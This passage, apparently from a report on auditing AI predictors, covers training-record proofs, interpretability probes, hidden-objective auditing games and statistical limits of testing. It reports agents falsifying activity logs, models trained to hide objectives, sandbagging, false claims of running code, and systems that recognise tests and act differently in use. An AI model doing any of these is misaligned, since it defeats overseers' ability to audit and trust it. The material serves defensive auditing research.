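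Later work tries to remove that assumption with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. Proving a whole training run this way is still impractical for large models. *OVIG* (2026) says current proof systems use a lot of resources and are hard to deploy at scale. It compares gradients instead, with some tolerance for harmless numerical differences.

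In the narrower proof that *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes, the developer first commits to the weights, so it can't change them later without detection. The auditor then chooses test sequences, and the developer proves how well the committed model does on them. For the operations that the benchmarks cover, a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof doesn't show how the developer trained the model, but it would stop the developer from swapping models between tests.

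ZkAudit, described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), comes closer to what an auditor of a predictor needs. The provider commits to the training data and the weights, proves that training on that data produced those weights, and later answers auditors' questions about both. An auditor could ask how many training records date from after the predictor's first public forecast.

LawZero's requirement is mostly a claim that certain things are absent, which is hard to verify because most statistical methods can show only that a developer used some data. *Training Witnesses* (2026) aims to prove also that a developer did not use some data, by checking a random sample of the training.

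Signed logs are simpler. Each entry includes a short cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, and the developer deposits the latest fingerprint with the auditor every day. The developer then can't rewrite last month's entries unnoticed, though it can still write a false entry today or leave one out. AI agents may also tamper with logs. *AI Safety* reports that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 developed ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another. About 7 per cent of the agents investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. If agents help run a predictor's training, a separate machine they can't reach should keep the log.

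Even perfect records of one training run leave out the runs that the developer threw away. Suppose a developer trains 50 predictors, all without any improper reward, and releases the one that most understates its customers' risks. The records of that run will show nothing wrong. But if the predictors' average errors vary by chance around zero with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the released predictor will understate customers' risks by about 4.5 points. To catch this, the auditor needs a register of every run, made before the run starts, and must compare it with the computing power the developer used. Small runs would still be easy to hide in a large company's computing budget.

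As a partial check, the auditor can ask for several small predictors trained by the documented recipe and measure their leans with ordinary queries. If those leans scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02 and the released predictor leans by 0.045, the developer may have left a selection step out of the documents. The comparison works only if large predictors vary about as much as small ones, and Krueger and colleagues' recommender is a reason to doubt that.

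## Looking for goals inside the network without holding the weights

To find out whether a finished network contains a planner that nobody meant to build, an auditor has to examine what happens inside it while it answers questions.

Suppose the auditor suspects that a predictor protects its developer's customers. On a mechanistic criterion, the predictor has this goal if its network contains three things:

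- *An outcome*: an internal state that represents customers looking safe.
- *A comparison*: a process that ranks possible answers by how likely they are to bring that outcome about.
- *An effect*: the result of the comparison changes the answer.

A good predictor may well have the first two anyway. It has to represent what makes a company look safe, and someone may ask it which of two forecasts would reassure investors more. The comparison amounts to a goal of the predictor's own only if it also changes answers to questions unrelated to reassurance.

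### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes a text. The auditor could run 1,000 questions through the predictor, record the activations at one layer, and train a probe to tell which questions concern a customer. If the probe does well on new questions, the information is present at that layer, though the network may not use it there.

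*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but the model doesn't need to plan.

To find out whether a network uses some information, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Ma and Rui (2026) did this with rhyming couplets in *Where's the Plan?*. If the first line ends in "fright", a model might end the second with "night". In the largest models of three families, probes that read the activations at the line break could often predict the coming rhyme, on average eight tokens (words or parts of words) ahead. In ordinary text, probes predicting that far ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

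Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a run with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it almost never did, although the probes had worked there too. Those two models take the rhyme from the last word of the first line, and replacing the activations at that word changed the result. A failed intervention is therefore evidence only about the position where the auditor tried it.

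Even if an auditor confirms that a model plans, the plan may not be a goal in LawZero's sense. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models complete the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". In the 14-billion-parameter model, internal features for "accountant" are active before it writes the article and help it choose "an" over "a". When the researchers switched such features off, the model got worse at choosing "an". This is planning on a very small scale, and it only helps the model write correct text. An auditor who counted every plan as a goal would fail any predictor that writes good explanations.

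### A network that plans its moves

The clearest case of all three ingredients comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of the game. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

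The experimenters guessed that the network tracks, for each square, which direction it will next push a box off that square. Probes with only 160 parameters confirmed this, and the decoded directions formed routes from boxes to targets. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is more qualitative. In some examples, the network began with a short route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one. The decoded plans also improved when the experimenters made the network wait for five steps before moving.

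To test causation, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels, each with a short and a long route for one box. They then altered the activations so that the network represented the long route. Alterations at the last layer made the network push the box the long way and solve the level 81 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for random alterations of about the same size.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went on to work out from the weights of a similar network how it makes plans. Some connections extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase it, and when two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The network stores the routes in 59 of its 96 channels. Erasing what those channels stored cut the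 solve rate by 58 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent.

Auditing a predictor would be much harder. In Sokoban, the player's goal is known, and each square of the board corresponds to a fixed place in the network. Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label 21 of the channels. A forecast about a company has no board, and the auditor would have to guess both the goal and how the network represents it.

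### A general detector for goals

In 2024, Xu and Rivera tried to build a single detector that recognises goal-directed networks whatever their goals. They based it on how often training gives a reward. Rewards are dense if nearly every step earns one and sparse if only a few do. They reasoned that a system trained on sparse rewards has to look further ahead, and that its behaviour follows from a simpler description of its goals.

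One experiment used copies of LLaMA-2-7B fine-tuned on maths problems. One copy learned from its errors on every token, and another from its error on a single random token in each text. A classifier learned to tell the two apart by their activations and was then tested on models fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems. It rated the one-token model as the most sparsely trained, a ten-token model next and the every-token model last.

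The classifier detected sparse training, which isn't the same as detecting a goal. All these models were learning to predict the next token, and nothing in the experiment gave them a preference about the world. LawZero's predictor gives one probability per statement, so such a detector could easily raise a false alarm on it. The detector could also pass a system that received a small reward at every step for protecting customers.

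Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they have no ground truth to test their classifiers against. In a taxi game, the classifiers rated the taxi's goal-directedness by examining its choice of action in each of 500 situations. When Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of those choices so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the rating should have fallen, but it stayed about the same.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such detector can work. Two networks may pursue the same goal through different internal states, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. A goal may also lie partly outside the network. For example, a mouse that searches for something yellow may reliably end up with cheese without representing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and had classifiers guess each network's task from its raw weights. With enough networks for a reliable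 result, the classifiers did no better than chance.

The task in that experiment was harder than an auditor's. Its classifiers had to generalise across separately trained networks and were given only weights, whereas an auditor can train a probe on the activations of the one predictor under audit. The result is good evidence against relying on a ready-made goal detector, but weaker evidence against looking for a specified goal in a particular network.

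### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for a named goal in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model saw a whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square, one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on a side and ranged from open floors to mazes. The researchers made ten grids for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, and ran the model ten times on each grid.

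The model chose good moves less often in grids that were larger or had more walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Only about 3 per cent of the model's moves were non-optimal. Of those, 75 per cent went towards the key, though some would have done so by chance. In a third version, two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67 per cent of runs.

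Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The pull towards the key is the closest thing in the study to a goal that nobody had assigned. But the probes for the grid's contents had no category for keys, so they can't show whether the model represented the key as something to collect.

The researchers recorded activations just before and just after the model reasoned in text. A probe used these activations and a square's coordinates to classify the square as the model's position, the goal, a wall or open floor. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe was right only 39 per cent of the time, while a small neural network reached 76 per cent. An auditor who used only linear probes would have missed much of this information. The decoded maps were imprecise, but even in the largest grids the most likely locations for the model and the goal were off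 by less than two squares on average.

Another probe tried to read the next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't work out later moves from its own earlier guesses. Reasoning changed what the probes could recover:

| What the probe had to get right | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The contents of a square | 75% | 60% |
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| All of the next five moves | 7.3% | Lower |

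Random guessing would get five moves right about 0.1 per cent of the time, but that baseline is easy to beat because routes often repeat a move. Reasoning seems to shift what the activations encode away from the map and the longer plan and towards the next step. An auditor would therefore get a different picture of the same model depending on whether they recorded activations before or after it reasoned.

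Arghal and colleagues also used the decoded maps to explain the model's mistakes. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, so the model may have been pursuing the goal with a faulty map. This is suggestive, but some wrong moves would also look right on a map with random errors. The real grid also accounted for more of the model's moves overall, about 87 per cent against 82.5 per cent for the decoded map.

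The interventions mostly failed. The researchers copied in activations from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations at all layers at once, and only at the grid's text or just before the move. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had decoded the map had no effect.

The goal's location affects this model's moves, because the model usually finds the goal. An auditor who had tried only the single-layer interventions would have wrongly concluded that the represented goal has no effect on them. The same mistake could lead an auditor to pass a predictor that has a hidden goal.

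### Whose goal is it?

GPT-OSS-20B's goal came from its prompt. A predictor's network will contain many goals that belong to the people it predicts, since it can't predict a con artist or a press officer without representing what they want.

*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) shows how finding a goal inside a network could mislead an auditor. A probe could read from a language model's activations what the sender of a message wanted, even when the sender hadn't said so. Some models nevertheless did not use this information and gave feedback that nobody had asked for. When the experimenters amplified the relevant activations, the share of replies that respected the sender's wishes rose to 0.98. The goal was present in the network and could control its output, but it was still the sender's.

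There is little sign that networks mark some goals as their own in a way an auditor could rely on. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 has separate representations for the emotions of the present speaker and of the other speaker, but the ones for the present speaker overlap with those that researchers extracted from stories about third parties. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), which studies how models represent good and bad states, says it is not known whether any such representation belongs exclusively to the model. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes a common view that even the assistant is just one of many characters a model computes. LawZero's predictor isn't meant to speak as an assistant, so it is unclear what "its own" would refer to.

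An auditor also cannot easily train a probe to recognise the predictor's own goals, because the training examples would have to be labelled with those goals, and whether the predictor has any is in dispute. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a similar problem with labelling lies. The best evidence that a person lied is an action that contradicts what they said, but a language model that only produces text takes no separate actions to compare with its statements.

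The auditor can instead test what a represented goal influences. For example, a press officer's wish to make the company look safe should affect the predictor's answers about what the officer will say, but not its answers to questions unrelated to the officer.

To run this test, the auditor trains a probe on texts about press officers and others who want a customer to look safe, and uses it to find the direction in the activations that represents this wish. The auditor then removes that direction while the predictor answers three kinds of question. Here are some invented results:

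| Question | Honest predictor | Predictor that protects customers |
|---|---|---|
| Will the customer's press officer deny an incident? | 0.94 → 0.60 | 0.94 → 0.60 |
| Do the server logs show an incident at the customer? | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.11 → 0.20 |
| Do the server logs show an incident at a firm that isn't a customer? | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.20 → 0.20 |

The first row confirms that the intervention works. Without it, an unchanged answer in the second row might mean only that the auditor altered the wrong layer, as in the grid world. The second row contains the evidence of a goal, and the third checks that the change is specific to customers.

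The auditor has to choose the questions carefully, because people's goals often affect the facts. A hacker's wish to break in makes a break-in more likely, so an honest predictor's estimate should fall if the auditor removes that wish. In the questions the auditor chooses, the holder of the goal must have no influence on the event and must not be a source of evidence about it.

Removing any direction may disturb the network a little, so the auditor should repeat the test with random directions of the same size. With 20 random directions, the original direction would have the largest effect by chance about one time in 21.

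A predictor trained on flattering articles about the customers could fail this test without comparing any outcomes. To look for the comparison itself, the auditor can reuse the rain questions from the test with altered effects, where the customer's probability of renewing its contract rises or falls with the answer. Any predictor that reads the question will represent that rule, so the auditor tests whether the rule affects the answer by copying the activations for the "falls" version into a run of the "rises" version. An honest predictor's estimate of rain should stay at 0.30, while the estimate of one that favours renewal should move from 0.33 towards 0.27. If the auditor finds activations that carry this effect, the next step is to check whether they also alter answers to ordinary questions that don't mention a contract.

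A predictor with a goal of its own could still pass if it represented that goal in a form that the probe, trained on human goals, didn't detect.

### Running the analysis on the developer's machines

None of these tests requires the auditor to hold the weights, because hosted inside access is enough. Nobody seems to have published an audit of a predictor done this way, but it might go as follows:

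1. The developer describes the network's layers and supplies a small dummy model with the same layout, so that the auditor can debug the code.
2. The developer commits to the weights, so that it can't swap models later.
3. The auditor submits the code, and the developer checks that it doesn't copy out the weights.
4. The code runs on a sealed machine without a network connection. The auditor supplies the questions in encrypted form, so that the developer can't prepare for them.
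5. The machine returns only the kinds of result that both sides agreed on beforehand.

The fifth step protects the developer and does little to limit a planned test. In GPT-OSS-20B, the activations for one token at one layer are 2,880 numbers, so returning them for three tokens in each of 200 questions would release about 1.7 million numbers. The press officer test with 20 random directions needs only 22 answers per question, or 4,400 numbers in all.

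Restricted access hinders exploration more. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel by hand, which is hard to do through a form that returns one score at a time. The developer could let the auditor view activations in a secure room without copying them. Some methods also take a lot of compute to host. Hanna and Ameisen relied on transcoders, extra networks that break activations into readable features, and Ma and Rui describe training them as effectively a second training run. Probes and simple interventions need much less compute.

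### Checking that the developer ran it faithfully

The auditor has to trust that the sealed machine holds the real predictor, that it ran the submitted code, and that nobody edited the results. Some processors can sign a statement of which program they ran, but the auditor must then trust the chip's maker and whoever set up the machine.

The auditor can compare the predictor's unaltered answers on the sealed machine with its answers to the same questions through query access. They should match, apart from variation between runs. The auditor can also include probes with known results. A probe for whether a question is in French should be right nearly every time, and one trained on shuffled yes-or-no labels should be right about half the time. These checks catch mistakes and careless cheating, but a determined developer could run the real predictor for the answers and invent the probe results.

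Test models can make it harder for the developer to falsify results. The auditor could take an open-weight model, train one copy to favour a particular company and leave another unchanged. The auditor runs the analysis on both copies on their own computers, then has the developer run the same code on the same copies. The two sets of results should match, apart from small differences caused by hardware.

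The developer may, however, recognise the test models and analyse only those honestly. It would be better for a trusted third party to make the altered copies from the predictor itself, inside the sealed machine, and give every model a random label. If the auditor submits 20 analyses, five of them on test models, and the developer falsifies four without knowing which are which, the chance that at least one of the four is on a test model is about 72 per cent.

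However, a dishonest developer would probably falsify only the results that look bad, rather than choosing at random. Most of the test models should therefore favour a company, so that their correct results look bad too.

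## How much a clean result proves

If an auditor finds no sign of a goal in a predictor, how much that proves depends on how often the same tests would find a goal that was there. Researchers estimate this by planting an objective in a model and testing whether auditors who don't know the objective can find it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a language model whose hidden objective was to earn high scores in ways its developers hadn't intended, and which had also been trained to conceal this. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams and one model are too few to establish a success rate, and a team can't repeat the test once it knows the answer. Auditors did much worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), where they had to identify models that deliberately underperformed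 on tests. At first they classified only one of five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. Once they could train the models, they classified two of five correctly.

### 56 models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, so they could run the search more than 11,000 times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in most answers, while others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only on certain subjects. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model, in a weaker or a stronger form, not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

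The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and usually had one extra tool. At the end, it named ten possible behaviours and succeeded if any was right.

| Extra tool | Access it needs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Query | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated tester | Query | 30.9% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, having it write the user's next message, or having it continue plain text | Query, with control over the prompt's format | 34.5–35.0% |
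| The same three techniques, with a second AI writing many varied prompts | Query, with control over the prompt's format | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | Inside | 22.3% |

Five of the tools needed inside access. They helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference on the corresponding models that had learned from conversations, and they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

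These results only partly support the 2024 argument by Casper and colleagues that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit. The best query tool missed the behaviour in 42 per cent of runs, but inside access did no better. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

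Some of the failures came from the investigator's own mistakes. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the investigator never used it. Models with altered activations often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following these up. A more capable investigator might therefore find more with the same access.

One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles the favouritism of a predictor that favours its developer's customers. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. With chat alone, the investigator rarely noticed this, and none of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped. But when the second AI had the model write users' messages, some of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs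 on models with the weaker training. LawZero's predictor doesn't write messages, so an auditor couldn't easily use this method on it.

Most of the 14 behaviours are also closer to habits than to goals in LawZero's sense. A model that always flatters people may not be pursuing any particular outcome. The success rates therefore measure how often an investigator notices odd behaviour, which is only the first step in testing for goals.

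### Flaws planted in prediction models

A trial on medical forecasts is closer to the audit of a predictor. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare over six months from 25 facts about each patient. They then made three flawed copies of each model. The first understated the risk for a subgroup of 6 to 13 per cent of patients by 1.0 in log-odds, much as a biased predictor might understate the risk at certain companies. The second reversed the effect of a known risk factor. The third added an implausible jump in risk at some age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

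The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, which could only send inputs and read the predictions. It audited each of the 32 models three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of models that had one. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest reversed effect. Since the three audits of a model always agreed, Liu and Yang counted the 72 audits as 24 independent cases and put the 95 per cent interval for the success rate at 80 to 99 per cent. In a separate comparison on two unaltered networks, access to the weights barely improved the auditor's description of what the networks computed.

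False alarms were a bigger problem. The auditor listed at least one fault in 21 of 24 audits of unaltered models. Of all its reports that a program could check, 60 per cent failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of these described features that were there but too small to count. About 15 per cent of the checkable reports described something that a later check couldn't find in the model.

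Liu and Yang wrote an ordinary program to search for the three kinds of flaw. It found all 24 flaws, and none of its reports failed the check. Its targeted search gave it an advantage, as did using the same measures as the check. The benefit of a targeted search is another reason to name the suspected outcome before testing. But GPT-6 Astra's prompt also named the three kinds of flaw, and the flaws were large, so the trial doesn't show how often an auditor would catch a small bias of a kind nobody had anticipated, in a predictor that accepts almost any statement instead of 25 facts.

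### Planted objectives and accidental ones

Someone who plants an objective in a model knows what it is and can check that it's there. They usually add it in a short round of training at the end. An objective that arose unnoticed could have developed gradually alongside the model's other abilities, and nobody would know what it was or whether it existed.

Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planting a behaviour with a short burst of training makes it easier to find, because the training changes a small and readable part of the network. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* on 61 small models made with seven training methods. When they mixed the planted examples into a later stage of the model's normal training, which is more realistic, the behaviour was often harder to find by examining the model's internals.

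Planting a decision rule in a model can also make the rule harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models with planted rules and found that the planting had damaged them. Their conversation score had fallen to about 86 per cent of the original model's, and their reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. Wang and colleagues then retrained the models with a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more visible the rule became through the logit lens, a tool that translates a network's intermediate activations into words.

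Published success rates could therefore be too high or too low for an accidental goal. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones. Models also vary in how clearly they show their planted behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) therefore filtered the smaller models in the AuditBench collection on this basis and tested seven.

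Kane and colleagues offer some of the best evidence on behaviours that nobody planted. They write blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and train a model on them while letting only a small, random share of the weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more readily than one that has to learn it from scratch. They first tried this on five pairs of models, with a behaviour planted in one model of each pair. Ten prompting attacks failed to tell the paired models apart, but the limited training did so for all five pairs.

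They then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. It never did this on their ordinary test prompts. When they allowed 5 per cent of the trainable weights to change, false claims reached 64 per cent of their level when all the trainable weights could change. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which other researchers had found in this model despite an extensive search.

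An auditor could adapt the method to a predictor. The developer would train one copy to understate the risks at its own customers and another to understate the risks at similar firms that aren't customers. If the first copy learned much more easily, the auditor would have reason to suspect that the original predictor already understated customers' risks to some degree. The developer would have to retrain the predictor on request, but the auditor wouldn't need a copy of the weights. One-sided training data could produce the same result without a goal. Kane and colleagues also have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

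### What 30,000 clean tests rule out

Suppose a system fails a share p of all tests. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/n. If an auditor runs 30,000 such tests and sees no failure, the failure rate is therefore below 1 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence.

A predictor that passes all 30,000 tests might still slant its answer to one question in a million. The tests would have about a 3 per cent chance of including such a question, and the auditor would need about three million tests for a 95 per cent chance. If the predictor answers ten million questions a year, it would slant about ten answers, and those could be the ten with the most at stake.

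The tests are also rarely independent. An auditor might write 1,000 templates and fill each with 30 company names. If the 30 answers from a template always succeed or fail together, the auditor really has 1,000 tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If n tests come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of tests is n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 questions are equivalent to about 1,900 independent tests.

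The calculation also assumes that the auditor can recognise a failure from a single test, but a forecast of 0.20 that should have been 0.22 looks normal. The 3/n limit therefore applies only to large failures, such as a rainfall estimate that jumps by 0.3 when the predictor is told that a contract depends on it. To rule out small biases, the auditor needs a narrow confidence interval for the average bias, as in the test with altered effects.

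### When the test questions differ from real ones

Even a very large test can mislead if it leaves out the questions that matter in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves how large the error can be. Imagine two models, one safe and one unsafe, that give the same answers except to certain trigger questions. Triggers make up a share ε of the test questions and at least a share δ of the questions in use. L is the difference in average harm between triggers and other questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. After m random test questions, every method of estimating the average harm in use has an expected error, for at least one of the two models, of at least

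(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m.

Suppose triggers are one in a million test questions but one in ten real ones, and L is 1. After 30,000 tests, the error is still at least 0.024. If the safe model does no harm, the true answer is either 0 or 0.1, and the tests barely help distinguish the two.

Choosing questions cleverly may not help. Srivastava shows that triggers can be scattered so that every question, however the auditor arrives at it, has the same small chance of being one. Triggers are then just as rare in use, so they do little harm on average. To make them common in use but impossible to find in tests, Srivastava assumes that someone in the outside world has a secret cryptographic key that produces them. That assumption fits sabotage better than it fits a goal that arose by accident.

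These are all worst cases. They show that undetectable models can exist, but not that any particular predictor is one. An auditor who suspects a bias towards customers would also ask about customers rather than send random questions.

Srivastava's paper also finds that, for auditors with inside access, the rarity of triggers in the tests no longer matters if a probe can recognise them from the network's internal state. If the probe is right 90 per cent of the time, both on triggers and on other questions, about 62,000 questions from real use and another 62,000 from the tests are enough to estimate the average harm to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence.

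However, most of the benefit seems to come from using real questions. By the same kind of calculation, an auditor who scored the model's answers to about 740 random questions from real use would get the same precision without a probe. An auditor who used a probe would also need known triggers to measure its accuracy, and finding those was the original problem. A random sample of customers' questions from the developer's logs may therefore be more useful than looking inside the network.

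### Systems that recognise a test

The calculations so far assume that a system treats a given question the same way in a test as in use. A system that recognises tests could answer neutrally in all of them and favour an outcome the rest of the time. A clean record would not distinguish this system from one with no goals. Cohen and colleagues gave this as a reason not to rely on tests of capable agents.

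Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, argues that more tests, or harder ones, can't solve the problem as long as the system can recognize them as tests. Current language models seem able to do this. Santos-Grueiro cites an experiment by Needham and colleagues in which models distinguished tests from real use well above chance, even after the researchers removed explicit signs of testing.

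A predictor could defeat most of the tests in this audit even if it sometimes failed to recognize them. Suppose it shifts its answers by 0.02 towards contract renewals when it detects real use, and mistakes one test in 100 for real use. The average shift in the tests is then 0.0002. To detect it, the auditor would need about two million pairs of questions instead of 196.

Santos-Grueiro also proves that the difference between a system's behaviour in tests and in use is limited by how much information about its situation reaches the parts of the network that make the decision. The auditor can reduce that information by making the tests look like ordinary use. This should be easier with LawZero's predictor than with an agent, because the predictor sees only the question and its context. But some test questions, such as one about last year's rain with a contract renewal attached, don't look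 much like ordinary use.

The auditor can train a separate classifier to tell the audit questions from those in the developer's logs. If it succeeds easily, the predictor could probably do the same, and the auditor should rewrite the questions. Even if it fails, a more capable predictor might detect a difference that the classifier missed.

The developer could also train the predictor to ignore such clues. Santos-Grueiro tried this on open-weight models, and it reduced all three kinds of context-dependent misbehaviour tested without a measurable loss of usefulness. In some cases, though, probes could still detect the clue in the network afterwards, so the model had kept the information it would need to behave differently.

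### From a clean result to a probability

Suppose that before the audit you think there is a 20 per cent chance that the predictor has a goal of the kind the tests look for. The tests wrongly flag 10 per cent of systems without such a goal. How much a clean result should reassure you depends on the share of systems *with* the goal that the tests catch. If that share is 60 per cent, the probability of a goal after a clean result is

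(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.08/0.80 = 10 per cent.

| Share of systems with the goal that the tests catch | Probability of a goal after a clean result | Probability of a goal after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 10% | 60% |
| 90% | 3% | 69% |

In the first row, the tests flag systems with and without the goal equally often, so neither a flag nor a pass is evidence about whether a system has the goal. Even a long list of passes on such tests shouldn't make anyone more confident that the goal is absent.

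AuditBench can supply only one of the two rates in this calculation. All 56 of its models had something to find, so its results don't show how often the investigator would report a fault in a model that had none. Liu and Yang's trial included unaltered models, and its auditor would have failed 88 per cent of them if every reported fault had counted as a failure. An alarm from such an auditor could raise a 20 per cent probability of a fault to 22 per cent at most.

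A second clean test helps only if it can catch systems that the first one misses. If the tests' errors are independent and each test catches 60 per cent of systems with goals, passing both lowers the probability that a system has goals from 20 per cent to about 5. If both tests miss the same systems, the probability stays at roughly 10 per cent, where it was after the first test. An auditor therefore learns more by combining different methods, such as altering effects, limiting training and inspecting the training records, than by asking another 10,000 questions of the same kind.

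The starting figure of 20 per cent is an assumption, and LawZero and its critics would probably choose very different ones. The auditor can avoid choosing one by reporting how much the result should change any starting figure. With a 60 per cent catch rate and 10 per cent false alarms, a clean result multiplies the odds of a goal by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, so someone who started at 50 per cent should end up at about 31 per cent.

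### Wording the verdict

A verdict should repeat what the auditor settled before the test, including the object, the range of questions and the access, and add the date and the test's error rates. Here is an invented example for the test with altered effects:

> Between 11 and 22 January 2027, we used query access to put 325 pairs of questions about past rainfall to version 3.2 of the predictor, without its scaffold. When we told the predictor that its answer would affect a customer's contract renewal, its answers moved towards renewal by 0.003 on average (95 per cent interval: −0.008 to 0.014), which is within the limit of 0.02 we had set beforehand. The same test caught 12 of 20 predictors trained to favour renewal and wrongly flagged 2 of 20 neutral ones. We did not test for other goals, and we did not test the scaffold or forecasts of future events.

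A reader can use the figures of 12 in 20 and 2 in 20 in the calculation above, but they are rough. Catching 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate of anywhere from 39 to 78 per cent. If the starting probability of a goal is 20 per cent and the false alarm rate is 10 per cent, the probability of a goal after a clean result could be from about 6 to 14 per cent. It would be higher if accidental goals are harder to catch than planted ones.

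The verdict should also say what would make it out of date:

| Change | Why the old verdict no longer applies | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New training, or a different checkpoint | The predictor is no longer the one the auditor tested | Every test of the predictor, and the inspection of training |
| A new scaffold | A different rule for releasing answers can steer outcomes even if the predictor doesn't | The inventory of outputs and the tests of released answers |
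| New tools or connections | The system can bring about outcomes that were previously out of reach | The inventory, and tests for those outcomes |
| A new use | The auditor didn't test these questions | Tests on a sample of the new questions |

Kane and colleagues' experiments suggest that even a little extra training can substantially change a model's behaviour. They used five models with planted behaviours that appeared only when a model was told that nobody would review its answers. After 100 steps of training on blatant examples, with only 5 per cent of the weights allowed to change, four of the five showed the behaviour without that cue, about as strongly as after full training.

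Customers can't tell when a developer has swapped or retrained a model. If the developer committed to the weights before the audit, the auditor can include the weights' cryptographic fingerprint in the verdict. An inspector with access to the developer's machines can later check that the predictor in use has the same fingerprint. The auditor should also keep some of the questions secret for the next audit.
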